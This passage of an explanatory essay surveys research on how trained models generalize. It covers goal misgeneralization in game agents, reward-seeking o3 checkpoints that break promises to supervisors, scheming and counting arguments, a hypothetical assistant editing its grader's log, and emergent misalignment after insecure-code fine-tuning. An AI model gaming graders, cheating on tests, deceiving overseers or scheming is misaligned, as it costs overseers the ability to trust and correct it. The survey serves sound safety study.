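Nobody had found a proof before, so no training document could have contained this one, though training documents could have contained many of its parts, such as known theorems, standard techniques and proofs of related results. Ruis and colleagues found that documents showing a procedure influenced a model's answers to simple mathematical questions. A model might also combine procedures from many sources when doing research.

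The proof rules out a simpler account, in which a model can only return stored answers or make small changes to them, but it doesn't show that the system worked by rules throughout. The system could have chosen each step because a similar step had worked in a similar proof, which is a kind of exemplar-based generalization. Every step of a correct proof has to satisfy strict rules, but a system can meet that requirement by proposing many steps and discarding those that fail a check.

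### Finding an answer once and getting it right every time

A model that can help prove an old conjecture may still miscount coffee mugs, partly because success is measured differently in the two tasks. A proof search needs to succeed only once. If a system has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, and can recognize a correct solution, 100 tries give it a 99.4 percent chance of success. In contrast, the consistency score for easy questions treats a single mistake as a failure, no matter how many other answers are correct.

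Success on new problems supports the view that models learn abstractions, either rules or reusable parts of procedures, that they can apply far from their training examples. Errors on easy problems would support the view that models retrieve stored examples if the errors became more common as questions became less like familiar ones, or if the wrong answers were correct for the familiar version. Scattered errors support neither view, since a system can apply the right rule and still make random mistakes.

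A company could tell these apart in the refund assistant by changing its limit. Suppose the assistant learned in training to send requests above $100 to a supervisor, and the company then raises the limit to $250 in its instructions. If the assistant still sends $180 requests to a supervisor but handles $80 and $400 requests correctly, it is following the old limit. If it also approves some $400 requests itself, the old limit doesn't explain all its errors. The company would have to repeat each request many times in different wordings, because an assistant that is right 97 percent of the time will usually pass a single test but still get about 300 of every 10,000 requests wrong.

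## Which goal a system has learned

An assistant that sends large refund requests to a supervisor may have learned to protect the company from costly mistakes, or to do whatever earns a high score in training. Both goals lead to the same behavior as long as the scoring is right, so a test needs a new situation in which they lead to different actions. Cue-conflict tests use the same method to separate features such as color and shape.

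Most research on learned goals uses reinforcement learning (RL). The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers use RL after pretraining to make language models better at tasks such as programming, where another program can score the result.

### The coin at the end of the level

The classic example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (systems that choose actions) on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. Once the agents could reach it reliably, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agents still got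 past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agents kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal, whereas an agent that had lost its skills would have died or become stuck. Goal misgeneralization could be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent can do more harm than an incompetent one.

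The coin was always in the same position, although the training levels varied a great deal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 different levels did only 3.63 percent better than a baseline that ignored the coin. That small lead may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued the coin far more often in the test. Suppose an agent that always runs right hits the coin by accident in half of those levels. It would still collect the coin in 99 percent of all training levels, so it would lose only 1 percent of its reward by having the wrong goal. A loss of about that size was enough for training to change the goal.

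Those extra levels were examples of the test situation, so they don't show how far the agent generalizes beyond its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports a stricter test. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. If it had relied on resemblance to its training levels, it should have done worse as the coin moved left, so it seems more likely to have learned a rule.

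An experiment with mazes gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the region where the cheese could appear in training. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably there.

We can score another maze experiment by feature-level bias, which shows which feature a learner prefers when two conflict. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, so its training rewards fit the goals of finding lines and finding yellow things equally well. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it usually went to the gem, and did so 89 percent of the time when the red line was not in its way. If its designers wanted it to find lines, its accuracy was 11 percent and its feature-level bias was 0.11 − 0.5,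 or −0.39. If they wanted it to find yellow things, the bias was +0.39.

CoinRun is harder to score this way, because an agent can pick up the coin on its way to the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and used that rate as the baseline for an agent that isn't pursuing coins.

Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization in a language model, DeepMind's Gopher. They gave it ten examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as "x + y − 3." When a new expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right values instead of copying the number of questions in the examples. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a needless question, such as what 6 was. It seemed to have learned the rule "ask something, then answer," which fit the examples as well as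 the intended rule, "ask for whatever is missing."

These experiments are now dated. The game agents were small networks trained on only one kind of game, and current language models are far more capable than Gopher. A capable model also represents the fact that a grader scores its work, which no CoinRun agent could do.

### What the grader wants

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it learns to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Earning high reward does not by itself make a model reward-seeking, since a model can earn it without any concept of a grader.

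Reward-seeking is harder to remove than the preference for the right-hand wall in CoinRun. Moving the coin away from the wall separated those two goals, because only reaching the coin earned the reward. Developers cannot separate grader approval from reward in this way, because the grader's judgment determines the reward. A model that follows the grader scores the same as one that does what the developers want when the grader is right, and higher when the grader is wrong. Adding varied training cases therefore cannot penalize a model for correctly predicting what the grader will approve.

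*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the goals apart after training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that read like ordinary pretraining text. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

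The researchers used documents because a statement in the prompt might not work. Some of the beliefs were implausible, such as the idea that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain way of writing loops, and a capable model might recognize the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like good behavior.

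The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each one broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Since the leadership's wishes were always the opposite of the grader's, we can convert these figures into a feature-level bias. The late checkpoint did what the leadership wanted 13 percent of the time in one condition and 9 percent in the other, which averages to 11 percent and gives a bias of −0.39. The early checkpoint did so 42 percent of the time, which gives a bias of −0.08. The late checkpoint's bias toward the grader was about as strong as the maze agent's bias toward yellow.

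The same trend appeared in tests unrelated to honesty. Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach the models that the grader and another authority wanted different coding styles, then measured habits such as using double quotes across 14 tests. The models sided with the grader more as RL went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. If RL had simply made the models more responsive to the documents, both kinds of preference should have grown.

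In another experiment, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with versions trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. On average, the original model shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, while the versions that had learned to cheat shifted theirs by 86.

This method nearly meets Hahn and Chater's requirement that knowledge of a rule must help cause the behavior. The documents changed what the model believed about the grader, and its actions in tasks that looked nothing like the documents changed to match. Stored coding tasks and their scores would not produce that change by themselves. The model must have combined a belief about the grader with some tendency to act on such beliefs.

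It remains unclear how general that tendency is. The upward trend appeared on only some tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. A model might think about graders when it writes code in a setting that resembles its RL training, but in chat rely on ordinary ideas of what pleases people.

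Reading the model's reasoning cannot reliably replace the test. In separate evaluations of two o3 checkpoints, the models mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

### How a trait spreads in training

Two works address why a model would become more sensitive to graders as RL continues, when nobody rewards it for thinking about them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when RL should produce reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes it more likely.

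Two simple pieces of mathematics help explain why that might be so. One describes how a trait can spread without being rewarded, and the other why variety helps a general strategy.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take the first piece from evolutionary biology. Give every possible response a score s for how strongly it shows some trait, and let T be the model's average score. A training step makes some responses more likely and others less. Let ω be a response's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the average is then

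ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The first term is a covariance, which is positive if responses that show the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in the score of a given response, and it is zero for any trait we can determine from the response alone.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, and each question comes with a hint from the user. The model follows the hint in half of its responses. Of these, 75 percent are correct, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The reward depends only on being correct, and one step of training multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.1 and of each wrong one by 0.9. For responses that follow the hint, the average multiplier is 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 1.05. Their share therefore rises from 50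 to 52.5 percent, because they are correct more often than the rest.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, with 0.5 billion weights, on arithmetic questions of this kind. They varied how often the hint was right, from 10 to 90 percent of the time, and then tested how much a wrong hint changed the model's answers. When at least half of the training hints had been right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

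This is surprising because correct arithmetic always earned the reward, while following the hint often did not. Copying a letter may be much easier for a model this small than working out (36 + 22) × 6. As in CoinRun, training strengthened a goal that was easy to learn and earned the reward often enough.

The Price equation tracked these changes closely, which is expected because it holds for any change in probabilities, whatever the cause. To calculate ω, Soubki and colleagues needed the model from after each training step as well as the one from before, so the equation describes a change after it has happened. Forecasting a change requires an additional assumption about which responses training will make more likely.

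The second piece of mathematics supplies such an assumption. Consider a rare strategy that the model uses with probability p. Suppose it always succeeds, other attempts fail, and each success raises p by a tenth. The model uses the strategy in a fraction p of its attempts, so on average p grows by 0.1 × p² per attempt. Growth is very slow while p is small, and then it takes off. The number of attempts before that happens is about

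10 / p

If a system initially uses a strategy in 1 in 100 attempts, its use of that strategy starts rising quickly after about 1,000 attempts. If it initially uses the strategy in 1 in 10,000 attempts, the rise starts after about 100,000.

Now let the model train in E different environments, each equally often. In every environment there is a local trick that works only there and starts at 1 in 100. There is also a general strategy that works everywhere and starts at 1 in 10,000. A local trick gets stronger only during attempts in its own environment, which are one in E of the total. The general strategy gets stronger from successes in all of them. The total numbers of attempts needed are therefore

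local tricks: 10 × E / p(local)

general strategy: 10 / p(general)

The general strategy takes off first if E is greater than p(local) / p(general), which is 100 here.

Suppose the developer has enough computing power for 200,000 attempts. With 10 environments, each gets 20,000 attempts, and the local tricks take off after 1,000 attempts in each. From then on nearly every attempt succeeds, so the general strategy has no advantage and stops growing. With the same total spread over 1,000 environments, each gets only 200 attempts, which is too few for a local trick to take off, and the general strategy takes off halfway through training.

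If the general strategy starts ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments to win. The boundary between the two outcomes is therefore a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also has a nearly straight boundary when the starting probability of reward-seeking is plotted against the variety of training.

The calculation does not determine which general strategy will win. "Do what the user wants" also works in many environments, and in a model that has read a great deal of human writing it may start out more common than "do what the grader rewards." The grader's mistakes then matter, because they give reward-seeking a slightly higher success rate. The outcome also depends on the assumption that a success in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarizes this approach and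 states that tendencies to act on a motivation generalize across domains according to similarity. If only closely related environments are similar enough, a supposedly general strategy has to become established separately in each group of them, and variety helps it less.

Some evidence supports both the sudden takeoff and the broad transfer. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played games in which using a key, the familiar action, usually worked, but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the models' initial training text were switches, RL taught the models to switch in 9 of 10 runs in one setup, and closed 83 percent of the gap to the best possible play. When switches were rarer, RL strengthened the familiar action and made the models play worse than they did without RL.

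In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the game's rules during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. How often a model had tried the hammer at a particular decision hardly predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run had improved sharply overall was a much better predictor. We should expect this if the model was learning one general policy about when to switch, but it is hard to explain if the model stored a separate response for each decision.

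### One goal or many responses

Asking which goal a system has learned assumes that it has one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described how a network could come to have a goal in a strong sense. Training searches for weights that give good results, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. A trained network might also search, by considering possible actions and choosing the one that scores best by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its internal standard need not match the reward it was trained on, and the problem of making the two match is called inner alignment.

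Training optimizes a network, but this alone does not make it a mesa-optimizer, which is a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. A network that recognizes images, for example, usually just computes a label. Whether a language model performs such a search depends on its internal computation, which good performance in training does not reveal.

Shard theory instead describes a person's values as a collection of "shards," influences on decisions that become active in some contexts and not in others. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the version that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed for people. In this account, when a friend smiles at your joke, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, making them more likely in similar situations. Over time this builds up a "friendship shard." *Shard Theory* also explains that sophisticated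 shards may act as if they were negotiating with one another, and that the theory is meant to apply to trained RL agents too.

A shard can be a rule, like a mesa-optimizer, and need not be a stored exemplar. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the example of a pattern that makes a system grab trash whenever its trash detector is active near the center of its view. This trigger is a strict condition on a few features. Proponents of the two views disagree mainly about how much of a system's behavior a single condition governs, and whether the system can find new means to the same end.

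The two accounts predict different behavior in new situations. Suppose the refund assistant discovers that it can edit the log its grader reads. If it searches for ways to get a high score, it may edit the log, although it has never done anything similar. If it is a collection of responses tied to contexts (shards), it will probably do what it usually does with logs. Its behavior in a situation that mixes features of several training contexts should then also depend on which shards become active, so small changes in the setting could change what it does.

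Langosco and colleagues built this distinction into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They add up the probability of an agent's behavior under many possible goals, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand. They then do the same for many possible "devices," which are fixed ways of responding without a goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and goals explain its behavior better than devices do. The researchers could calculate this explicitly for a small grid world. The result still depends on the prior weights, so someone who thinks devices are very likely could reach a different answer from the same behavior.

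Some of their other results fit shard theory better than a single goal. In one game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one helped the agent earn more reward. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. An agent that planned how to open chests would have ignored the spare keys, so this one had apparently learned to collect keys for their own sake.

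Even in CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted future reward had learned to value a location. If one goal guided the whole network, both parts should have learned it.

By contrast, a single tendency to use new information about the grader explains the o3 results more simply than separate responses do. Opposite beliefs about the grader led the late checkpoint to make opposite choices about honesty, and similar beliefs also affected its coding style. These results don't establish that the model was searching for ways to please the grader, because in each test the researchers gave it two known options to choose from. A stronger test would require the model to find its own way of pleasing the grader.

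The answer may differ between networks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in more than 250 new environments. Brown and Young found that salient features influenced how the agents behaved. That fits the agent that preferred yellow to lines, and it suggests that researchers can better predict a learned goal by measuring which features a network detects most easily.

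### Counting possible goals

Some people argue that we can estimate which goals training will produce without such experiments. The most discussed case is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that ordinary training methods would produce a model that schemes. The estimate was for a model somewhat above human level that pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation, and had trained on varied, long real-world tasks.

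One reason for concern is a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form, in which we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys and should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For scheming, the Xs are long-term goals. A model with almost any long-term goal, such as more paper clips or more prime numbers, could have a reason to perform well in training and wait for a chance to pursue it. Far fewer goals would make a model perform well because it wants what its developers want. If training picked a goal at random from those that lead to good performance, it would probably pick a schemer's.

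A related argument is that training may favor schemers because networks tend to learn simple solutions first. The goals that people intend are complicated, while a schemer can have nearly any long-term goal, including very simple ones. However, a schemer has to work out repeatedly that good behavior serves its hidden goal, which takes computation that a model with the intended goal doesn't need.

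Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. There are far more ways to fit the training data and fail on new data than to fit it and succeed, yet networks often succeed.

Singhal and colleagues trained a transformer to label strings of 0s and 1s. Its training examples left out 948,576 of the possible 20-digit strings. Each of these could have either label, so there were 2⁹⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to fit the training data. Nearly all of them would be right on only about half of the new strings, so counting them would suggest that the transformer should do no better than chance. It got almost every new 20-digit string right, but on 25-digit strings it did no better than chance. The number of possible wrong answers was enormous in both cases and did not determine the result, which depended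 on whether training could find the rule.

Belrose and Pope also object to the assumption that every goal is equally likely, because the odds then depend on how we divide up the goals. Making paper clips could count as one goal, or as hundreds if we count each size of paper clip separately, even though the network is the same. Their third objection is that a network may not have goals apart from its behavior. On that view, we describe a system as having a goal because of how it behaves, so training does not pick one from a set of possible inner goals.

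The CoinRun results support the claim that training does not pick goals at random. Many goals would have fit the training levels, such as reaching a tall wall or reaching the coin, but agents trained from different random starting points consistently learned to run right. This consistency is evidence against the counting argument, but it offers developers little reassurance because running right was the wrong goal.

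The reply therefore removes one argument for expecting scheming but does not show that scheming is unlikely. The account of how traits spread gives a different reason for concern, which does not rely on counting goals. A hidden motive will spread if it arises at least occasionally and is associated with higher reward than the alternatives. This process does not favor a schemer that performs no better than a well-meaning model, so the concern depends on how often such motives arise and whether anything in training rewards them more.

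The two sides also predict different patterns of failure. If Belrose and Pope are right, a model should extend its trained behavior to new situations much as it extends any other skill, with mistakes that depend on what its training covered and what was easy to learn. A schemer should behave well wherever it thinks someone could correct it, however strange the situation, and change its behavior only where it sees a real chance to gain power. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about whether anyone reads a certain log. If the copies then behaved differently in situations recorded in that log, that would be evidence that good behavior depends on whether the model thinks it is being watched. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out a schemer, which might not have believed the documents or might not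 have thought misbehaving was worth the risk.

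## Emergent misalignment from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. Afterward, it sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, in which it praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

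### The same code for a different reason

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, because choosing questions by their results inflates the rate.

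Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe how the three sets differ.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Flawed code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
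| Educational | Flawed code, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | The same flawed code | No |

The secure set shows that further training on code does not cause the problem by itself. The educational set is more informative because its answers are the same as those in the insecure set. A model that only learned to reproduce those answers would turn out the same after training on either set. The sets differ in what an answer implies about its writer. A programmer who gives a teacher the flawed example she asked for is helping her, while one who gives the same code to an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational set was harmless because its answers don't imply bad intentions.

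Dubiński and colleagues later found that this control could also produce misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational set and saw almost none on the standard questions. But when they put each question inside a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. With the same note, models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have limited the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training requests rather than preventing it. In GPT-4o, only 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned on the same test.

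Insecure code is also a fairly weak cause of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it, each with two random seeds, and only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. Bad advice works more reliably. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, from health to car repair, and every field caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Correct answers to the same questions did not cause it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All four became misaligned, at rates between 17 and 35 percent.

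### A trait that training strengthens

One explanation is that the model generalizes through an abstraction. Pretraining text contains many characters who are malicious in whatever they do, so a network that predicts such text well may represent malice as a general trait. Strengthening that trait would make flawed code more probable in all 6,000 examples, and it would also change the model's answers about medicine or politics. Researchers call a set of dispositions like this a persona. Such a persona would work much like a rule that applies to nearly every prompt.

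Wang and colleagues looked for such a trait inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features like those traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, artificially strengthened each one, and then narrowed these down to the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

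OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature associated with the ordinary helpful assistant. Its activity fell more than any other feature's in misaligned models, and strengthening it brought their misalignment score below 1 percent.

The effect also occurred when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward gives the model much less information than a written example does, so they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the trained models' reasoning.

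Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random almost never had this effect. Only a fifth of the features that looked relevant caused misalignment, and the kind varied. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to strict views about gender, and a third to calls for mass mobilization. Some features that could cause misalignment in an aligned model could not be used to remove it from a fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning probably did not work mainly through them.

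If fine-tuning always strengthens the same trait, it should change every model in much the same way. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that it does. They described each model's misalignment as a direction in its internal activity and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pairs scored above 0.8.

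Li and colleagues found that this agreement does not extend to all training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced directions with a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The medical model's misalignment rate was 4.5 percent. It fell to 1.3 percent when they removed the model's own direction and rose to 15.3 percent when they instead removed the insecure-code direction, so a single shared direction cannot explain the effects of both kinds of training.

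### Why the broad solution wins

Even if there are several such traits, we still need to explain why training strengthens a broad one when it could teach the model to misbehave on a single subject. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and has a lower loss on the training data. For a similar reason, training favored the general procedure in the network that added on dials.

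*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Soligo and colleagues reached a narrow solution by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. Ordinary training seems unlikely to find such a solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better answers elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well.

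The timing of the effect is harder to reconcile with this account. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints from the models that became misaligned on insecure code. On average, these models had learned 93 percent of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. If the models learned to write insecure code by becoming malicious in general, misalignment should have developed alongside their progress on the coding task.

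The way misalignment was measured may partly explain the delay. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as misaligned only if it differed significantly from a model trained on secure code, so a trait could have grown for some time before they detected it. Houghton and Kapatsinski showed how a similar difference in thresholds could make verb classes appear before individual verbs.

### Closeness to the training prompts

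The other explanation is that harmful behavior spreads from the training examples to whatever resembles them. To test this, Li and colleagues recorded how models represented the training prompts and 822 test prompts before harmful fine-tuning. They measured each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt, which is a prototype measure rather than an exemplar one. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and training set. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

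That correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the answers to groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest. In three of the four training sets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code set did not show this overlap, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole pattern.

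The researchers also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as Python functions. Misalignment was on average 52.5 percent lower in models trained on the code versions than in models trained on the advice versions. The standard test questions ask for advice and opinions, so the advice versions are closer to them in form. If the models had simply learned to be malicious, the format should have made less difference.

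Format may also explain a result from Vetter and colleagues. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Either the question-and-answer form or the language model's phrasing could explain the difference.

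An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that training data can cause broad misalignment without machine phrasing. They fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website, and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, so part of the effect may be general damage from further training.

Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning. The model's activity on each question before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores afterward. Some of this may be because some questions invite harmful answers more than others. But the same model answered different questions badly after training on different bad data, so the questions cannot be the only cause.

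Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, harm had no consistent relation to distance from the training data. The average correlation was −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give the model a general evil persona. The result counts against a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but a persona that became more active as prompts got closer to the training data would still produce the correlation they found after fine-tuning.

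Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changed its meaning. Depending on the tokens, the average harm score of the answers could change by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance from the training data again did not predict which tokens would have this effect. A direction they had fitted to other prompts predicted it better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

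Similarity to the training examples can help explain where harmful answers appear, but not their content, since nothing in the insecure code concerns dictators or medicine. The model must have learned that material in pretraining, and a persona is one way it could be organized. Both explanations may be partly right, with fine-tuning strengthening a persona and similarity influencing when it becomes active.

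### Misalignment with a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were for normal dishes without fish. Learning a narrow rule such as "poison the fish" should affect only fish recipes, while learning a general malicious trait should affect answers to every kind of question.

The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when asked what to do about being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model had learned something broader than poisoning recipes, but the misalignment appeared only in contexts related to fish or the sea.

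Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations in the training data also produced misalignment that rarely showed on the standard questions. When 20 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 percent when the instructions also asked for the answer as a Python string. With 90 percent insecure code, the model still looked safe on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time with the Python instruction.

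Later training on harmless examples can also leave a model with such a trigger. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples. The model then did well on the standard questions, but with the Python instruction, 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

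The clearest sign that similarity to the training examples matters comes from inoculation prompting. In this method, developers train the model with an instruction that makes the bad behavior acceptable, aiming for it to behave well when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the original one.

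Some of them also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters," which means the opposite of the original instruction but shares most of its words. A model that applied the original instruction as a rule should not have reacted this way. However, results varied widely between runs, and with a different training instruction, only very similar wordings brought the behavior back.

### How far a behavior spreads

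*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines personas and similarity in one account. It proposes that a model has a default persona, the ordinary assistant that appears without special instructions, which also influences its behavior under other instructions. Training in a context close to the default should change this shared persona and affect behavior widely, while training in a more distant context should mostly change a local persona.

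To test this, they varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts. This gave them 120 fine-tuned models. They then measured how narrowly each behavior had generalized:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

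After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant," it did so in 56.0 percent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 percent under others, a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. Behaviors generalized more narrowly the farther the training prompt was from the default persona. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

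Zhao and colleagues also changed this distance deliberately. They first trained a model to respond to unrelated web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would have by default, then taught it to cheat under the same prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 points more common under that prompt than under others, but the first step eliminated this difference.

Similarity between prompts could also explain these results, so they do not establish that the personas form a hierarchy. A prompt close to the default may also be close to most other prompts, just as a prototype is close to most members of its category. A behavior trained under such a prompt would then spread most widely even if behaviors only spread to similar contexts. To separate the explanations, researchers could train a model under one of two prompts that are close to each other but far from the default, and test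 whether the behavior spreads to the other.

Some evidence from inside the models favors a shared component. Zhao and colleagues replaced parts of a fine-tuned model's activity with the original model's. Behaviors that generalized broadly depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every context, while narrow behaviors depended more on the system prompt.

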